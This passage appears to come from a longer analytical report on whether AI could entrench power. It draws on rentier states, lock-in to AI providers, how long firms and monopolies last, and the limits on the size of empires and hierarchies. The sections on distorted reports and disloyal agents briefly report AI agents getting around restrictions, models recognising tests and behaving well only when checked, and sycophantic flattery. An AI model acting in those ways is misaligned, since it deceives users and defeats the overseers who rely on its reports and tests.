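Some governments already get their income from sources that depend little on most of their people's work. Rulers of these rentier states depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes in a wider argument about AI. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the token, the unit of text that language models process, predicts that governments funded by AI would likewise lose their incentive to look after citizens. Saudi Arabia and Oman, however, have shared much of their oil wealth, and most of their citizens do not live in abject poverty. What they mainly lack is political power. The proposed tax would itself make governments more dependent on AI revenue, though *Position* recommends that they adopt it while they still have reasons to care what citizens think.

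Political scientists disagree about whether oil entrenches autocracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross reexamined the data in 2014 and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after about 1980. They pointed to the 1970s, when many governments took over the oil income that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, the timing supports the bargaining argument, because oil can free a ruler from relying on taxpayers only once the ruler receives the income.

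The strongest argument against the fear of automation is that Norway became a rich oil producer without becoming less democratic. Clark and colleagues cite Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States as countries where democratic institutions were well established before the oil money arrived. They expect resource income to keep autocracies in place but not to undermine established democracies. By analogy, countries that secure voting rights and public control over AI revenue before they automate may not need the threat of exit afterwards.

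This is a good reason to make such rules early, but a fully automated state would depend less on people than Norway or the Gulf monarchies do. Norway kept taxing its people heavily, and its government still needed them as workers, officials and soldiers. Even the Gulf monarchies need workers, many of them migrants, to run their economies. A fully automated state could ignore an election if the AI systems enforcing its orders obeyed the government instead of the law.

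### Leaving an AI provider

People can also depend on the companies that supply their AI. These companies need their customers' payments, which gives customers more leverage than citizens of an automated state would have. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, some threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, noting that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Those users could leave, but they were too few to matter much to OpenAI, and they could not take the model with them.

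A business or ministry that switches AI models has to rewrite instructions, reconnect software and test the new model on work that the old one did reliably. If it had customized a closed model, it usually has to redo the customization. In February 2026, when President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, he gave the Defense Department and other similarly dependent agencies six months to phase them out.

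The law can reduce some of these barriers to switching. European data protection law lets people who have given a company personal data take that data to a competitor. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to help business customers move their data and bans charges for switching from January 2027. But a user can transfer years of conversations to a new assistant and still find that it behaves differently from the old one.

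Customers can protect themselves better by running a model whose *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, are available to download. The developer then cannot raise the price, change the model's behavior or cut off access. Anthropic did cut off some customers in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operated.

The cost depends on the size of the model. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, so running the model at a useful speed takes a server with several specialized chips. A hospital could buy one, but few households could. Others can rent computing power from a company that hosts the model, and switch hosts if they are dissatisfied. Users may have to accept somewhat weaker performance than the best closed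 models offer.

A country has further reason to want its own copy of a model if all the leading providers answer to one foreign government, because changing companies would not free it from that government's pressure. A downloaded model would keep working through a dispute, but it would also keep the values and hidden flaws its developers had given it, unless someone found and removed them. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a model with open training data and code as well as open weights. Outsiders can examine how its developers made it and train a changed version, although they will probably still need imported chips for the training.

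## How long do dominant firms and monopolies last?

People who depend on a company can leave it only while another offers something comparable, so it matters how long one company can dominate its market. Most companies disappear within a few decades, and most very large ones eventually shrink. But market leaders often keep their position for a long time, and they have usually operated under governments that could overrule them.

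### How quickly companies disappear

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped. A surviving company's chance of dying in the next year was roughly the same at every age. Their estimates of the time it takes for half of a group of companies to die ranged from 7 to 12 years, depending on the statistical method.

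At a constant hazard rate, very few companies survive for long. A ten-year half-life means a hazard of about 6.7 percent a year, which leaves half of the companies after ten years and 1 in 1,024 after a century. British companies have survived at a similar rate. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that 19 of 1,513 survived the 70 years from 1948, which implies a half-life of about 11 years.

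However, an average can hide a few very durable companies. Daepp and colleagues found that companies that started larger lived longer, and that more companies may reach old age than a constant yearly risk of failure would predict. Suppose 99 of every 100 companies have a ten-year half-life and the other has only a 0.5 percent chance of failing each year. After a century, about six out of every seven survivors would be the durable kind. The death rate of typical institutions is therefore poor evidence about the most durable ones, which are the concern with lock-in.

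### What became of the giants of 1912

*Marshall's "Trees" and the Global "Forest"* (Hannah 1999) tracks the world's hundred largest industrial companies of 1912 through to 1995. Forty-eight disappeared, most often because another company bought them, and only 19 were still in the top hundred in 1995. The median company's stock market value, adjusted for the general rise in American industrial share prices, had fallen to 40 percent of its 1912 level by 1995 or by the time the company disappeared. By the same measure, Procter & Gamble and Du Pont each grew more than sevenfold, which may be why people remember them better than Central Leather or Hohenlohe Iron and Steel.

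The giants still lasted far longer than ordinary companies. It took 33 years for a quarter of them to disappear, while a group with a ten-year half-life loses a quarter of its members in about four years.

Some of the challengers came from countries that had no giants in 1912, such as Japan, which had 21 of the top hundred in 1995. Its government had protected several young industries from foreign competitors, so in this case political division between countries helped produce new rivals. Competition can also strengthen the companies that survive it. Sixty percent of the British giants were still independent in 1995, compared with 48 percent of the American ones, and Hannah suggests that British companies lasted better because free trade had already tested them by 1912. The group included only 15 British companies, so the difference could also be luck.

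### How long leaders keep their lead

A company can survive for a century but lose its market lead early on. *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (Sutton, 2007) studied leadership in 45 Japanese manufacturing industries over 23 years. Mergers between leading companies were rare in Japan, so they did not obscure which companies had overtaken others.

Whether a twenty-year lead is long depends on how long leads would last by chance. Sutton's benchmark is a market in which the gap between the leader and a rival changes at random, with no tendency to widen or narrow. Leads can last surprisingly long in such a market, because a gap that has grown large may take many years to close. A long lead therefore does not prove that the leader is better or has shut others out.

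In Sutton's 2004 working paper, the second-largest company in the fifth year of the data overtook the largest within the next fifteen years in 11 of the 45 industries. The random model predicted about 15, with a 95 percent range of 9 to 19, so this result alone could be chance. But for two of the four starting years Sutton tried, the results fell outside the range, and leaders generally kept their position somewhat longer than the model predicted. No company that entered an industry during the period overtook its leader.

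The economist Dennis Mueller began a related line of research on whether high profits persist. *Profits in the Long Run* (1986) covered almost 600 large American manufacturers from 1950 to 1972. Economists in this tradition usually model each company's profits with the equation *xₜ* = *a* + *λxₜ₋₁*, where *x* is the gap between its profit rate and the average, *λ* is the share of last year's gap that carries over, and *a* is an advantage that recurs every year. The gap eventually settles at *a*/(1 − *λ*). If *a* is 2 percentage points and *λ* is 0.5, a company that starts 20 points above average falls to 12 points above after one year and 8 after two, but never below 4.

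Mueller found that unusually high profits moved toward the average, but the most profitable companies tended to stay above it. The equation projects that such an advantage will last forever, which 22 years of data cannot confirm. According to Sutton, Mueller acknowledged that judging the degree of persistence is subjective.

### Why turnover can accompany rising concentration

Big companies as a group can hold a growing share of an economy even while individual companies are replaced. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses American tax records and finds that concentration rose persistently between 1918 and 2018. From the early 1930s to 2018, the share of all corporate assets held by the largest 1 percent of corporations rose from 70 to 97 percent, and the share held by the largest 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent. Concentration rose more strongly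 in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale after that.

These figures measure how much the largest companies hold, whichever companies they are. Walmart replaced Sears as America's largest retailer around 1990 and then grew far larger than Sears had ever been, so retail became more concentrated even though the market leader changed.

Mergers can raise turnover and concentration at the same time. They account for 45 percent of the company deaths that Daepp and colleagues counted, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 percent. If four companies each have a quarter of a market and two merge, the merger counts as a death, but customers have three choices instead of four and the largest company has half the market. Half of Germany's 1912 giants merged into two combines, IG Farben and Vereinigte Stahlwerke, in the 1920s. Some reappeared after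 the Second World War, when the Allied occupiers broke up the combines.

Concentration can rise without reducing customers' choice. Kwon and colleagues point out that a large company may enter many new local markets, raising its national share while giving each town another place to shop. They also found no long-term upward trend in profitability. One might expect such a trend if the largest companies were becoming freer to overcharge.

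### Five dominant positions

| Company and market | Approximate period of dominance | What weakened or ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil, US oil refining | 1880 to 1911 | Competitors with new oil fields, then a court-ordered breakup |
| De Beers, rough diamonds | 1890 to 2000 | Mines in other countries that sold outside its cartel |
| AT&T, US telephone service | 1913 to 1984 | New technology and regulators who admitted competitors, then a breakup |
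| IBM, mainframe computers | 1960 to 1990 | Smaller computers, with some help from antitrust pressure |
| Google, internet search | Mid-2000s onward | Still dominant when a court restricted its contracts in 2025 |

These companies are famous cases, so their dominance probably lasted longer than that of typical market leaders. In most of these cases, new technology or new competitors weakened the company before or while the government acted. Standard Oil's share of American refining had fallen from about 90 percent to roughly 65 percent by 1911, partly because others found oil in Texas. AT&T's competitors could carry long-distance calls by microwave instead of laying their own cables, but they still needed regulators to let them connect to its network. That network was a monopoly partly because the government had long protected it.

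The American government sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982. By then small computers were already making mainframes less important. The government's pressure may still have helped competition, because in 1969 IBM began to sell software separately from its machines, which made it easier for independent software companies to grow.

De Beers lasted longest. The United States, the most active antitrust enforcer of the time, sued it in 1945, but the court found that it lacked jurisdiction over the company. South Africa's government had little reason to break up a company that kept the price of diamonds, a major export, high. Production in Russia, Australia and Canada, over which neither De Beers nor South Africa had authority, eventually ended the company's control of the market.

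In 2024 an American judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google's share of American searches had risen from about 80 percent in 2009 to nearly 90 percent in 2020. In 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search, but he banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some data with competitors.

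### How much depended on a stronger state

Some dominant firms decline without being broken up. In 1912 U.S. Steel was the world's most valuable industrial company, worth nearly twice as much as Standard Oil of New Jersey, according to a ranking from Hannah's research that Kay reproduces in *Never has the cult of gigantism gone so far*. The Supreme Court declined to break it up in 1920. U.S. Steel then performed abysmally, in Hannah's judgment, while some of the companies created by the Standard Oil and Du Pont breakups were among the best American performers.

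Hannah also discusses George Stigler's suggestion that U.S. Steel gave up market share deliberately. A dominant company may earn more by charging high prices for a while than by cutting them to keep competitors out, and letting competitors grow can make it look respectable to antitrust authorities. Hannah doubts that this explains much of the giants' decline, since their managers mostly seem to have been struggling. To the extent that Stigler was right, the government influenced U.S. Steel even though it did not break the company up.

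Every company in these studies also operated under a state, whose courts enforced its debts and contracts and whose police would have stopped it from burning down a competitor's factory or forcing customers to stay. The East India Company had fewer such limits. It ruled much of India and by the early nineteenth century had an army of about 200,000. But Britain still had the power to overrule the company, and took away its trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833 and its territories in 1858, after a huge rebellion in India. A world government would have no higher authority that could overrule it.

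### Who leads in AI

The lead among publicly available AI models has changed hands much faster than the lead in Sutton's industries. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from unnamed models, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for most of a year until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024. Google reached first place that August, xAI in February 2025, and Google again the next month. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. xAI was less than two years old when it took the lead on Chatbot Arena, whereas no newcomer took the lead in any of Sutton's 45 industries.

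By late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but public rankings may misstate who is ahead. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic disclosed three internal models from August, September and November, the last of which was well ahead of the company's best public model. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November.

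Frequent changes of leader show that the top companies have been close enough for a single new model to put a different one ahead, but not that a competitor could close a much larger gap. If AI does more of the research behind the next model, being ahead could start to help a company extend its lead, unlike in Sutton's random benchmark, and a single company might even outgrow the rest of the world economy.

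Open models, whose weights anyone can download, limit how much a leader can exploit its position. In 2024 the research organization Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. In late 2026 the best open models, mostly Chinese, were still some months behind. But when progress speeds up, the same lag in months can mean a larger difference in ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. At that pace, a competitor that stays six months behind is almost twice as many points behind as before. The limit on leaders also depends on developers continuing to release open models.

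### Natural monopoly and the cost of entry

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that the leading AI companies compete fiercely, but that the economics of the industry may push it toward concentration. Developing a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, data and talent, while running more copies of it costs comparatively little, and one model can serve many industries. Korinek and Vipra warn that the market could tip toward one company, and that companies that own other parts of the supply chain, such as cloud computing, could use them to favor their own models.

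In a natural monopoly, one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. Suppose a model costs $4 billion to develop and 10 cents per task to run, and customers want 10 billion tasks done. One company can do this for 50 cents per task. Two companies that each develop a model and split the market need 90 cents. If development cost only $400 million, the figures would be 14 and 18 cents, and customers might pay the extra 4 cents to have a choice.

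The cost of training affects how easily new firms can enter the market. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's models in response to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that AI companies adopt common limits on development. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

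An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or a little over three months on 30,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $140 million, which many large companies and governments could afford. A newcomer might spend even less by downloading an open-weight model and improving it, because training after the initial stage can add a lot of ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored almost the same at predicting text before that later training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities after it.

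In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, worries that training at this scale would be hard to monitor under an international agreement. The same scale may also make AI hard to monopolize. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that Kaplan's figure covers "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more computing power. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, so a competitor might need more computing power to match the same model.

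The cost of one training run also leaves out the experiments a company runs to learn how to do it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to *L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *C*⁰·⁴⁵, where *L* is research labor, human or AI, and *C* is computing power for experiments. In this model, a newcomer with the leader's research labor but a tenth of its computing power would progress at about 35 percent of the leader's speed. With a tenth of both, it would progress at a tenth of the leader's speed.

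Companies also guard what they learn from these experiments. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

A newcomer with a good model would then need enough chips to serve its customers. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. During a shortage, companies that have already secured chips have an advantage over newcomers, although a leader that cannot serve everyone leaves customers for others. Kaplan's figures suggest that many organizations could afford to train a model close to the frontier, but far fewer could keep up with the leaders for long.

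Governments can still overrule AI companies, as the American order to stop using Anthropic's models showed. They could break up a dominant company or make it share its technology. They could also merge the leading developers into one national project, which would count as several company deaths even though it left only one developer. Standard Oil had to obey the Supreme Court because it could not resist the state. A government whose soldiers, police and officials relied on one company's AI might find it much harder to enforce such a ruling against that company.

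## Why did empires and firms stop growing, and does AI remove the limit?

Large states and companies have suffered from *diseconomies of scale*, meaning that their costs rise faster than their size. Orders arrive late, reports get distorted, and distant officials serve their own interests. These problems have helped, by accident, to keep the world divided. If growth always made states and companies more efficient, the largest would eventually absorb the others, and nobody would have a rival to turn to. Most of these problems come from the limitations of human messengers, managers and officials, so AI could reduce them.

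### Five thousand years of empires

Taagepera (1978), in *Size and Duration of Empires*, used historical atlases to measure the world's three largest states at intervals since 3000 BC. The largest state covered about 100,000 square kilometers in 3000 BC and 34 million, a quarter of the Earth's land outside Antarctica, when the British Empire peaked around 1920. He identified three jumps in size, around 2800 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600.

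Taagepera attributed the first jump in the size of states to cities, from which rulers could govern the surrounding country. For two thousand years afterwards, no state exceeded 1.3 million square kilometers. A circle of that area has a radius of about 650 kilometers, roughly a week's ride for a messenger without fresh horses. Rulers had no reliable way to delegate power to a governor and later revoke it, so governors who lived farther away than that tended to become independent princes.

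Taagepera thought the Medes and Persians solved this problem around 600 BC by dividing their territory into provinces under governors whom the king could dismiss. Relays of horses also sped up the king's messages. By 500 BC the Persian Empire covered 5.5 million square kilometers. The third jump came when European technology began to advance faster than it could spread to the peoples Europeans were conquering. That advantage shrank as others acquired the technology, and most European empires broke up. But Taagepera expected the telegraph and the airplane to prevent a return to the small states of earlier periods.

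He also fitted an S-shaped curve to the peaks in the combined area of the three largest states. It projects that they will hold only 75 percent of the world's land in AD 3000, which would put a world state many centuries away. He said the data suggest this but warned against treating it as a firm prediction. By his figures, the three largest states held about 53 percent of the land in 1925 and 32 percent in 1975, so the recent trend has been away from a world state. But a smooth curve is no help in predicting a sudden jump. The largest state grew more than fivefold between 650 and 500 BC, which nobody could have projected from the previous two thousand years. If AI improves delegation as much as the Persians did, the curve is a poor guide to what comes next.

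The data are also rough. In Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires*, the ancient historian Sean Manning points out that specialists now doubt the existence of the Median empire, which Taagepera's list puts at 3 million square kilometers in 600 BC. Manning also added up the modern countries that Persia once ruled and got 6.9 million square kilometers, a quarter more than Taagepera's figure. Areas are hard to estimate partly because it is often unclear whether a king controlled a desert he claimed. Without the Medes, the second jump would remain, since Persia's conquests are well documented, but it would come after 550 BC and be steeper. A bigger problem is that area is a poor measure of power, as Taagepera acknowledged. For example, Canada ranks second in his list for 1975.

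*Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) found that the top empires grew larger over five millennia but did not last longer. They tended to spend about 180 years at half their maximum size or more, or 100 years if lesser major states are included. States that grew slowly tended to last longer. Taagepera and Nemčok suggest that once an empire stops growing, a rising share of its people coordinate others instead of producing things, and the empire eventually collapses. AI could weaken this cause of collapse by doing the coordination with few resources. Their evidence also comes mostly from premodern states. Only 12 of the 98 major empires they list in *Empires*, another chapter of the same book, date from 1800 or later.

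### Why faster travel did not produce a world state

Marchetti and Ausubel propose in *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires* (2013) that an empire can extend no farther than about 14 days' travel from its capital. Persian couriers needed about 15 days to reach the remotest provinces, and the Trans-Siberian Railway put Vladivostok 14 days from the Russian capital. Their measurements rely heavily on Taagepera's. They suggest that subjects must renew their submission every lunar month, an instinct they trace to prehistoric competition for mates, and they call this explanation a "daring anthropological leap". Spain and Britain ruled far beyond the 14-day limit by appointing viceroys, a solution they consider weak and dangerous.

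After the airplane arrived, the European empires broke up and the number of independent countries more than doubled. This seems to count against the view that travel time was the main limit on the size of empires. Proponents of that view agree that the airplane made a global empire possible, but suggest that politics may need a couple more generations to catch up.

In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore explained the size of countries differently. Large countries spread the cost of government over more taxpayers, but they have to impose one policy on people who want different things. In the model, the world's population is spread evenly along a line, and people's preferences differ more the farther apart they live. Each country has one government at its midpoint, which costs the same however many people it serves.

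Let *k* be the cost of a government and *s* the share of the world's people in each country. Each person pays *k*/*s* toward their government, and people live an average distance of *s*/4 from it. If each unit of distance makes a person worse off by *h*, the average burden is *k*/*s* + *hs*/4, which is lowest when *s* = 2√(*k*/*h*). With *k* = 0.01 and *h* = 1, the best size is 0.2, so the world would have five countries.

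In Alesina and Spolaore's model, voters create more countries than is efficient, because people near a border gain from seceding and ignore the costs to those they leave behind. Dictators create fewer, because they can neglect people far from the center. Freer trade also allows more countries, since a small state can sell to the whole world without ruling it. The model explains why the number of countries grew as democracy and trade spread after 1945 better than the travel-time theory does, although two world wars also left the European powers too weak to hold their colonies.

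### What a hierarchy loses

Companies also face limits, even when they can telephone every branch. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) argued that they lose control because information has to pass through many people. He cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people retell a story or copy a drawing one after another. After eighteen people had copied a drawing of an owl, it had become a recognizable cat.

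*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) sets out Williamson's model. Each manager supervises *s* people, and each hand-off preserves a fraction *α* of what the superior intended. A firm with *n* levels has *n* − 1 hand-offs and *s*ⁿ⁻¹ workers at the bottom. If a worker who received perfect instructions would produce one unit, the firm's output is (*αs*)ⁿ⁻¹. Another level multiplies the workforce by *s* but output by only *αs*. The cost per worker, including a share of the managers' pay, stays roughly constant, so eventually another level costs more than it brings in.

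Small differences in *α* have large effects. After six hand-offs, 90 percent fidelity leaves 53 percent of the original intention, while 99 percent fidelity leaves 94 percent. Suppose each manager supervises ten people, and each worker costs $70,000 a year and would produce $100,000 worth of goods under perfect instructions. At 90 percent fidelity, a firm with three hand-offs has 1,000 workers who produce $72,900 each, and makes a profit of $2.9 million. With a fourth hand-off, it has 10,000 workers who produce about $65,600 each, and it loses money. At 99 percent fidelity, a firm with ten hand-offs could direct ten billion workers, more than the population of the Earth, and each would still produce about $90,000, so in this model a modest improvement in communication removes the limit on size.

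Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, objected that the limit depends on how supervision works. If employees know when they are being checked, they can slack off the rest of the time, and loss of control may limit the firm's size. If they can't tell, the number of levels imposes no limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result, saying that Camacho and White refuted it mathematically in a 1981 paper. But the two models deal with different losses, since surprise inspections can make a worker more diligent without making a garbled instruction clearer. McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational diseconomies of scale*, describe another loss that clearer messages would not prevent. In their model, people at each level profit from knowing things their superiors don't, and the resulting loss grows with the length of the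 hierarchy.

Evidence for Williamson's particular mechanism is mixed. In *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, Canbäck (2004) found that bureaucratic problems reduced growth and profitability among 784 large American manufacturers. Economies of scale and organizing into separate divisions helped offset this. But the number of levels in the hierarchy, his measure of distorted communication, had no significant effect on growth. Weak incentives and insular managers may have mattered more.

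Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, whatever its size. A boss with a slightly wrong picture of events asks slightly wrong questions, so the answers make the picture worse. In eight of the ten simulated runs they show, control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions. If they are right, even a world government would eventually lose control. But control collapsed only after they changed the model so that distortion grew faster as information got worse. In an earlier version, control varied but never collapsed.

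### Delay and distorted reports

The telegraph removed most of the delay in sending orders long before AI, but rulers still needed somebody on the spot whose judgment they trusted. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Patel (2025) imagines a company that can copy its chief executive. Copies of an "AI Sundar", named after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace 30,000 middle managers and carry out a single vision. Patel is 25 percent confident that AI firms will work roughly like this. A government could post similar copies in every province. They could act at once and do roughly what the ruler would have ordered, which no viceroy could guarantee.

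No technology can send a message faster than light. On Earth this matters only for very fast decisions. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives the examples of financial trading and drone combat, where a system may have to respond within milliseconds and cannot wait for a distant controller. Light takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. If Marchetti and Ausubel's 14 days applied to radio messages, an empire could extend about 80 times as far as Neptune, the outermost planet, but could not reach another star.

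A government on Earth therefore couldn't command distant settlements from day to day, but it could send AI systems with fixed goals to govern them. Those settlements would be independent in practice but might keep the same values, so distance wouldn't necessarily prevent value lock-in.

AI systems can also pass a message through any number of levels without changing a word. Each could supervise far more subordinates than a human manager can, so a hierarchy would need fewer levels. In Patel's firm, copies exchange their internal representations directly and almost never misunderstand one another. An ambiguous order stays ambiguous when it is passed on word for word, but copies of one model would tend to interpret it the same way.

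AI is less certain to make reports honest. Developers train AI assistants partly on people's approval, which can reward telling people what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The economist Kenneth Boulding warned in 1966 that the leaders of large, authoritarian organizations were likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds". A ruler who relied on flattering AI advisers could end up in the same position, even if every message between the advisers arrived intact.

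### Disloyal agents and scarce attention

Patel argues that an AI firm would have no conflict of interest between the company and its workers. But he expects the conflict between the firm and its owners to get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the business and the shareholders almost nothing. A ruler or an electorate that governed through AI would be in the shareholders' position. Instead of keeping thousands of officials loyal, a government would have to make one model loyal, and its success or failure would affect every office.

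AI companies have not yet solved the problem of controlling their agents. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their agents had gotten around restrictions. Calvo and Wellisz's distinction applies here too, because Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell a test from real use, so a model might behave well only when somebody is checking. But the operator of an AI system can record everything it does and run the same situation a thousand times with small changes, which no employer could do with a human official.

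A shortage of attention limits central control even when subordinates are loyal and accurate, because nobody at headquarters has time to consider everything they report. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a headquarters that oversees *N* local units but can process information about only *K* of them. For those units, coordination multiplies the value of a manager's efforts by *λ*. A manager who works without headquarters gets a share *a* of what the same effort would add in partnership with it. Central ownership is sure to be more efficient if

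*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + *a*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

Suppose there are 100 units and *a* is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of 20 units, this condition holds only if coordination makes the managers' efforts about six times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, coordination only has to make their efforts a little over 20 percent more valuable.

AI probably eases the limit on attention more than any other limit, because an organization can get more attention by buying more computing power. Patel suggests that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for the central AI running the company. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that AI systems would also create more situations for headquarters to consider. And a human ruler would still read and think at human speed, so they could use the extra attention only by leaving most decisions to AI.

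### Local knowledge

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because much of the knowledge it needs is scattered among people who cannot fully put it into words. A shopkeeper knows which customers will wait for a late delivery, and a truck driver knows which trips are half empty. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show why such knowledge favors local ownership. Suppose the manager of a café is the only person who can know the neighborhood's tastes. She has more reason to learn them if she owns the café, because she can then profit from them even if she falls out with the franchise. But if AI can extract this knowledge from sales records and recordings of her work, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge.

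Some companies began to centralize decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest companies' share of American retail sales has risen from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research that links such concentration to information technology.

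The economist Daron Acemoglu is more doubtful. In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work*, he cites Hayek's remark that this kind of knowledge "cannot enter into statistics", which suggests that even a very powerful language model could not capture it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI may do worse with rare situations and unusual tastes, for which it has little data, but expect it to improve as it becomes able to learn from fewer examples.

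In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to the branches. Managers at headquarters often know more than those at the branches about marketing and supply chains. If AI gives a restaurant owner the same skills, she may no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this but think firms will still centralize where the gains from coordination are large. Like the restaurant owner, a province that wanted to secede might use AI to do more for itself, such as running its own courts, taxes and defenses. But a central government that controlled the chips and the best models could keep these abilities from the provinces.

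Patel describes another limit on central planning, which he takes from the writer Gwern Branwen. A company needs an independent measure of whether its internal plans succeed, and market profits and losses provide one. A company that took over the whole economy would have no competitors or market prices to reveal its mistakes. AI does not remove this problem. But inefficiency stops an organization from growing only while others can outperform it or refuse to join, and by the time the problem became severe, the company would have no rivals left.

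### Varied preferences

In Alesina and Spolaore's model, AI could make countries larger or smaller. If it reduced *k*, the cost of running a government, to a quarter, the best size for a country would halve because small countries would be cheaper to run. AI could also help governments tailor services to individuals, which would reduce *h*, the burden of being ruled from far away. Cutting *h* to a quarter would double the best size. In the earlier example of five countries, *h* would have to fall by 96 percent before a single world state was best, and by more if *k* fell too.

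A government can tailor lessons, medical care and tax forms to each person, but not decisions that apply to everyone, such as whether to go to war. Better information about what people want does not settle disagreements over these decisions. Some people will also object to an AI system making such decisions, however well it understands them.

But disagreement limits the size of a state only if the people who disagree can leave, vote or rebel. A dictator with loyal AI soldiers and police could ignore them.

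### Errors that every copy shares

An organization run by copies of one model would lose the variety that human officials bring. Suppose 100 provincial governors each have a 1 percent chance of misjudging a crisis. If their errors are independent, on average one of them gets it wrong, and the others can help. If all 100 are copies that reason from the same information, they have a 99 percent chance of all being right and a 1 percent chance of all being wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but a disaster in every province at once is far more likely with the copies.

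Something similar has already happened with ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

Checking one company's model against another's might not help enough. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one set of tests, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Choosing models that differ more would also mean giving up some of the easy communication and common purpose that make Patel's firm efficient.

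Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies from 2025 in which groups of AI agents often did no better than a single strong one. They see this as a reason to expect more centralization, but it is also a problem for the firm Patel describes, which consists of millions of agents. Groups of agents have since become much more capable, so this weakness may not last. Errors that the agents share are harder to eliminate, because they come from the copying that makes the agents cheap and consistent. A state with rivals could lose a war or a market through such an error, but the rivals would survive to correct it, whereas a world government would have to recover on its own.

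## Are two great powers more stable than many, and which describes the AI rivalry?

When there are several rival states, some may survive another's mistakes, but it is not obvious how many rivals that takes. Since the 1960s, political scientists have argued over whether a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. Most of them wanted to prevent a third world war. Their answers bear only partly on lock-in, because an arrangement that keeps the peace can also keep bad governments in power.

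### Three kinds of stability

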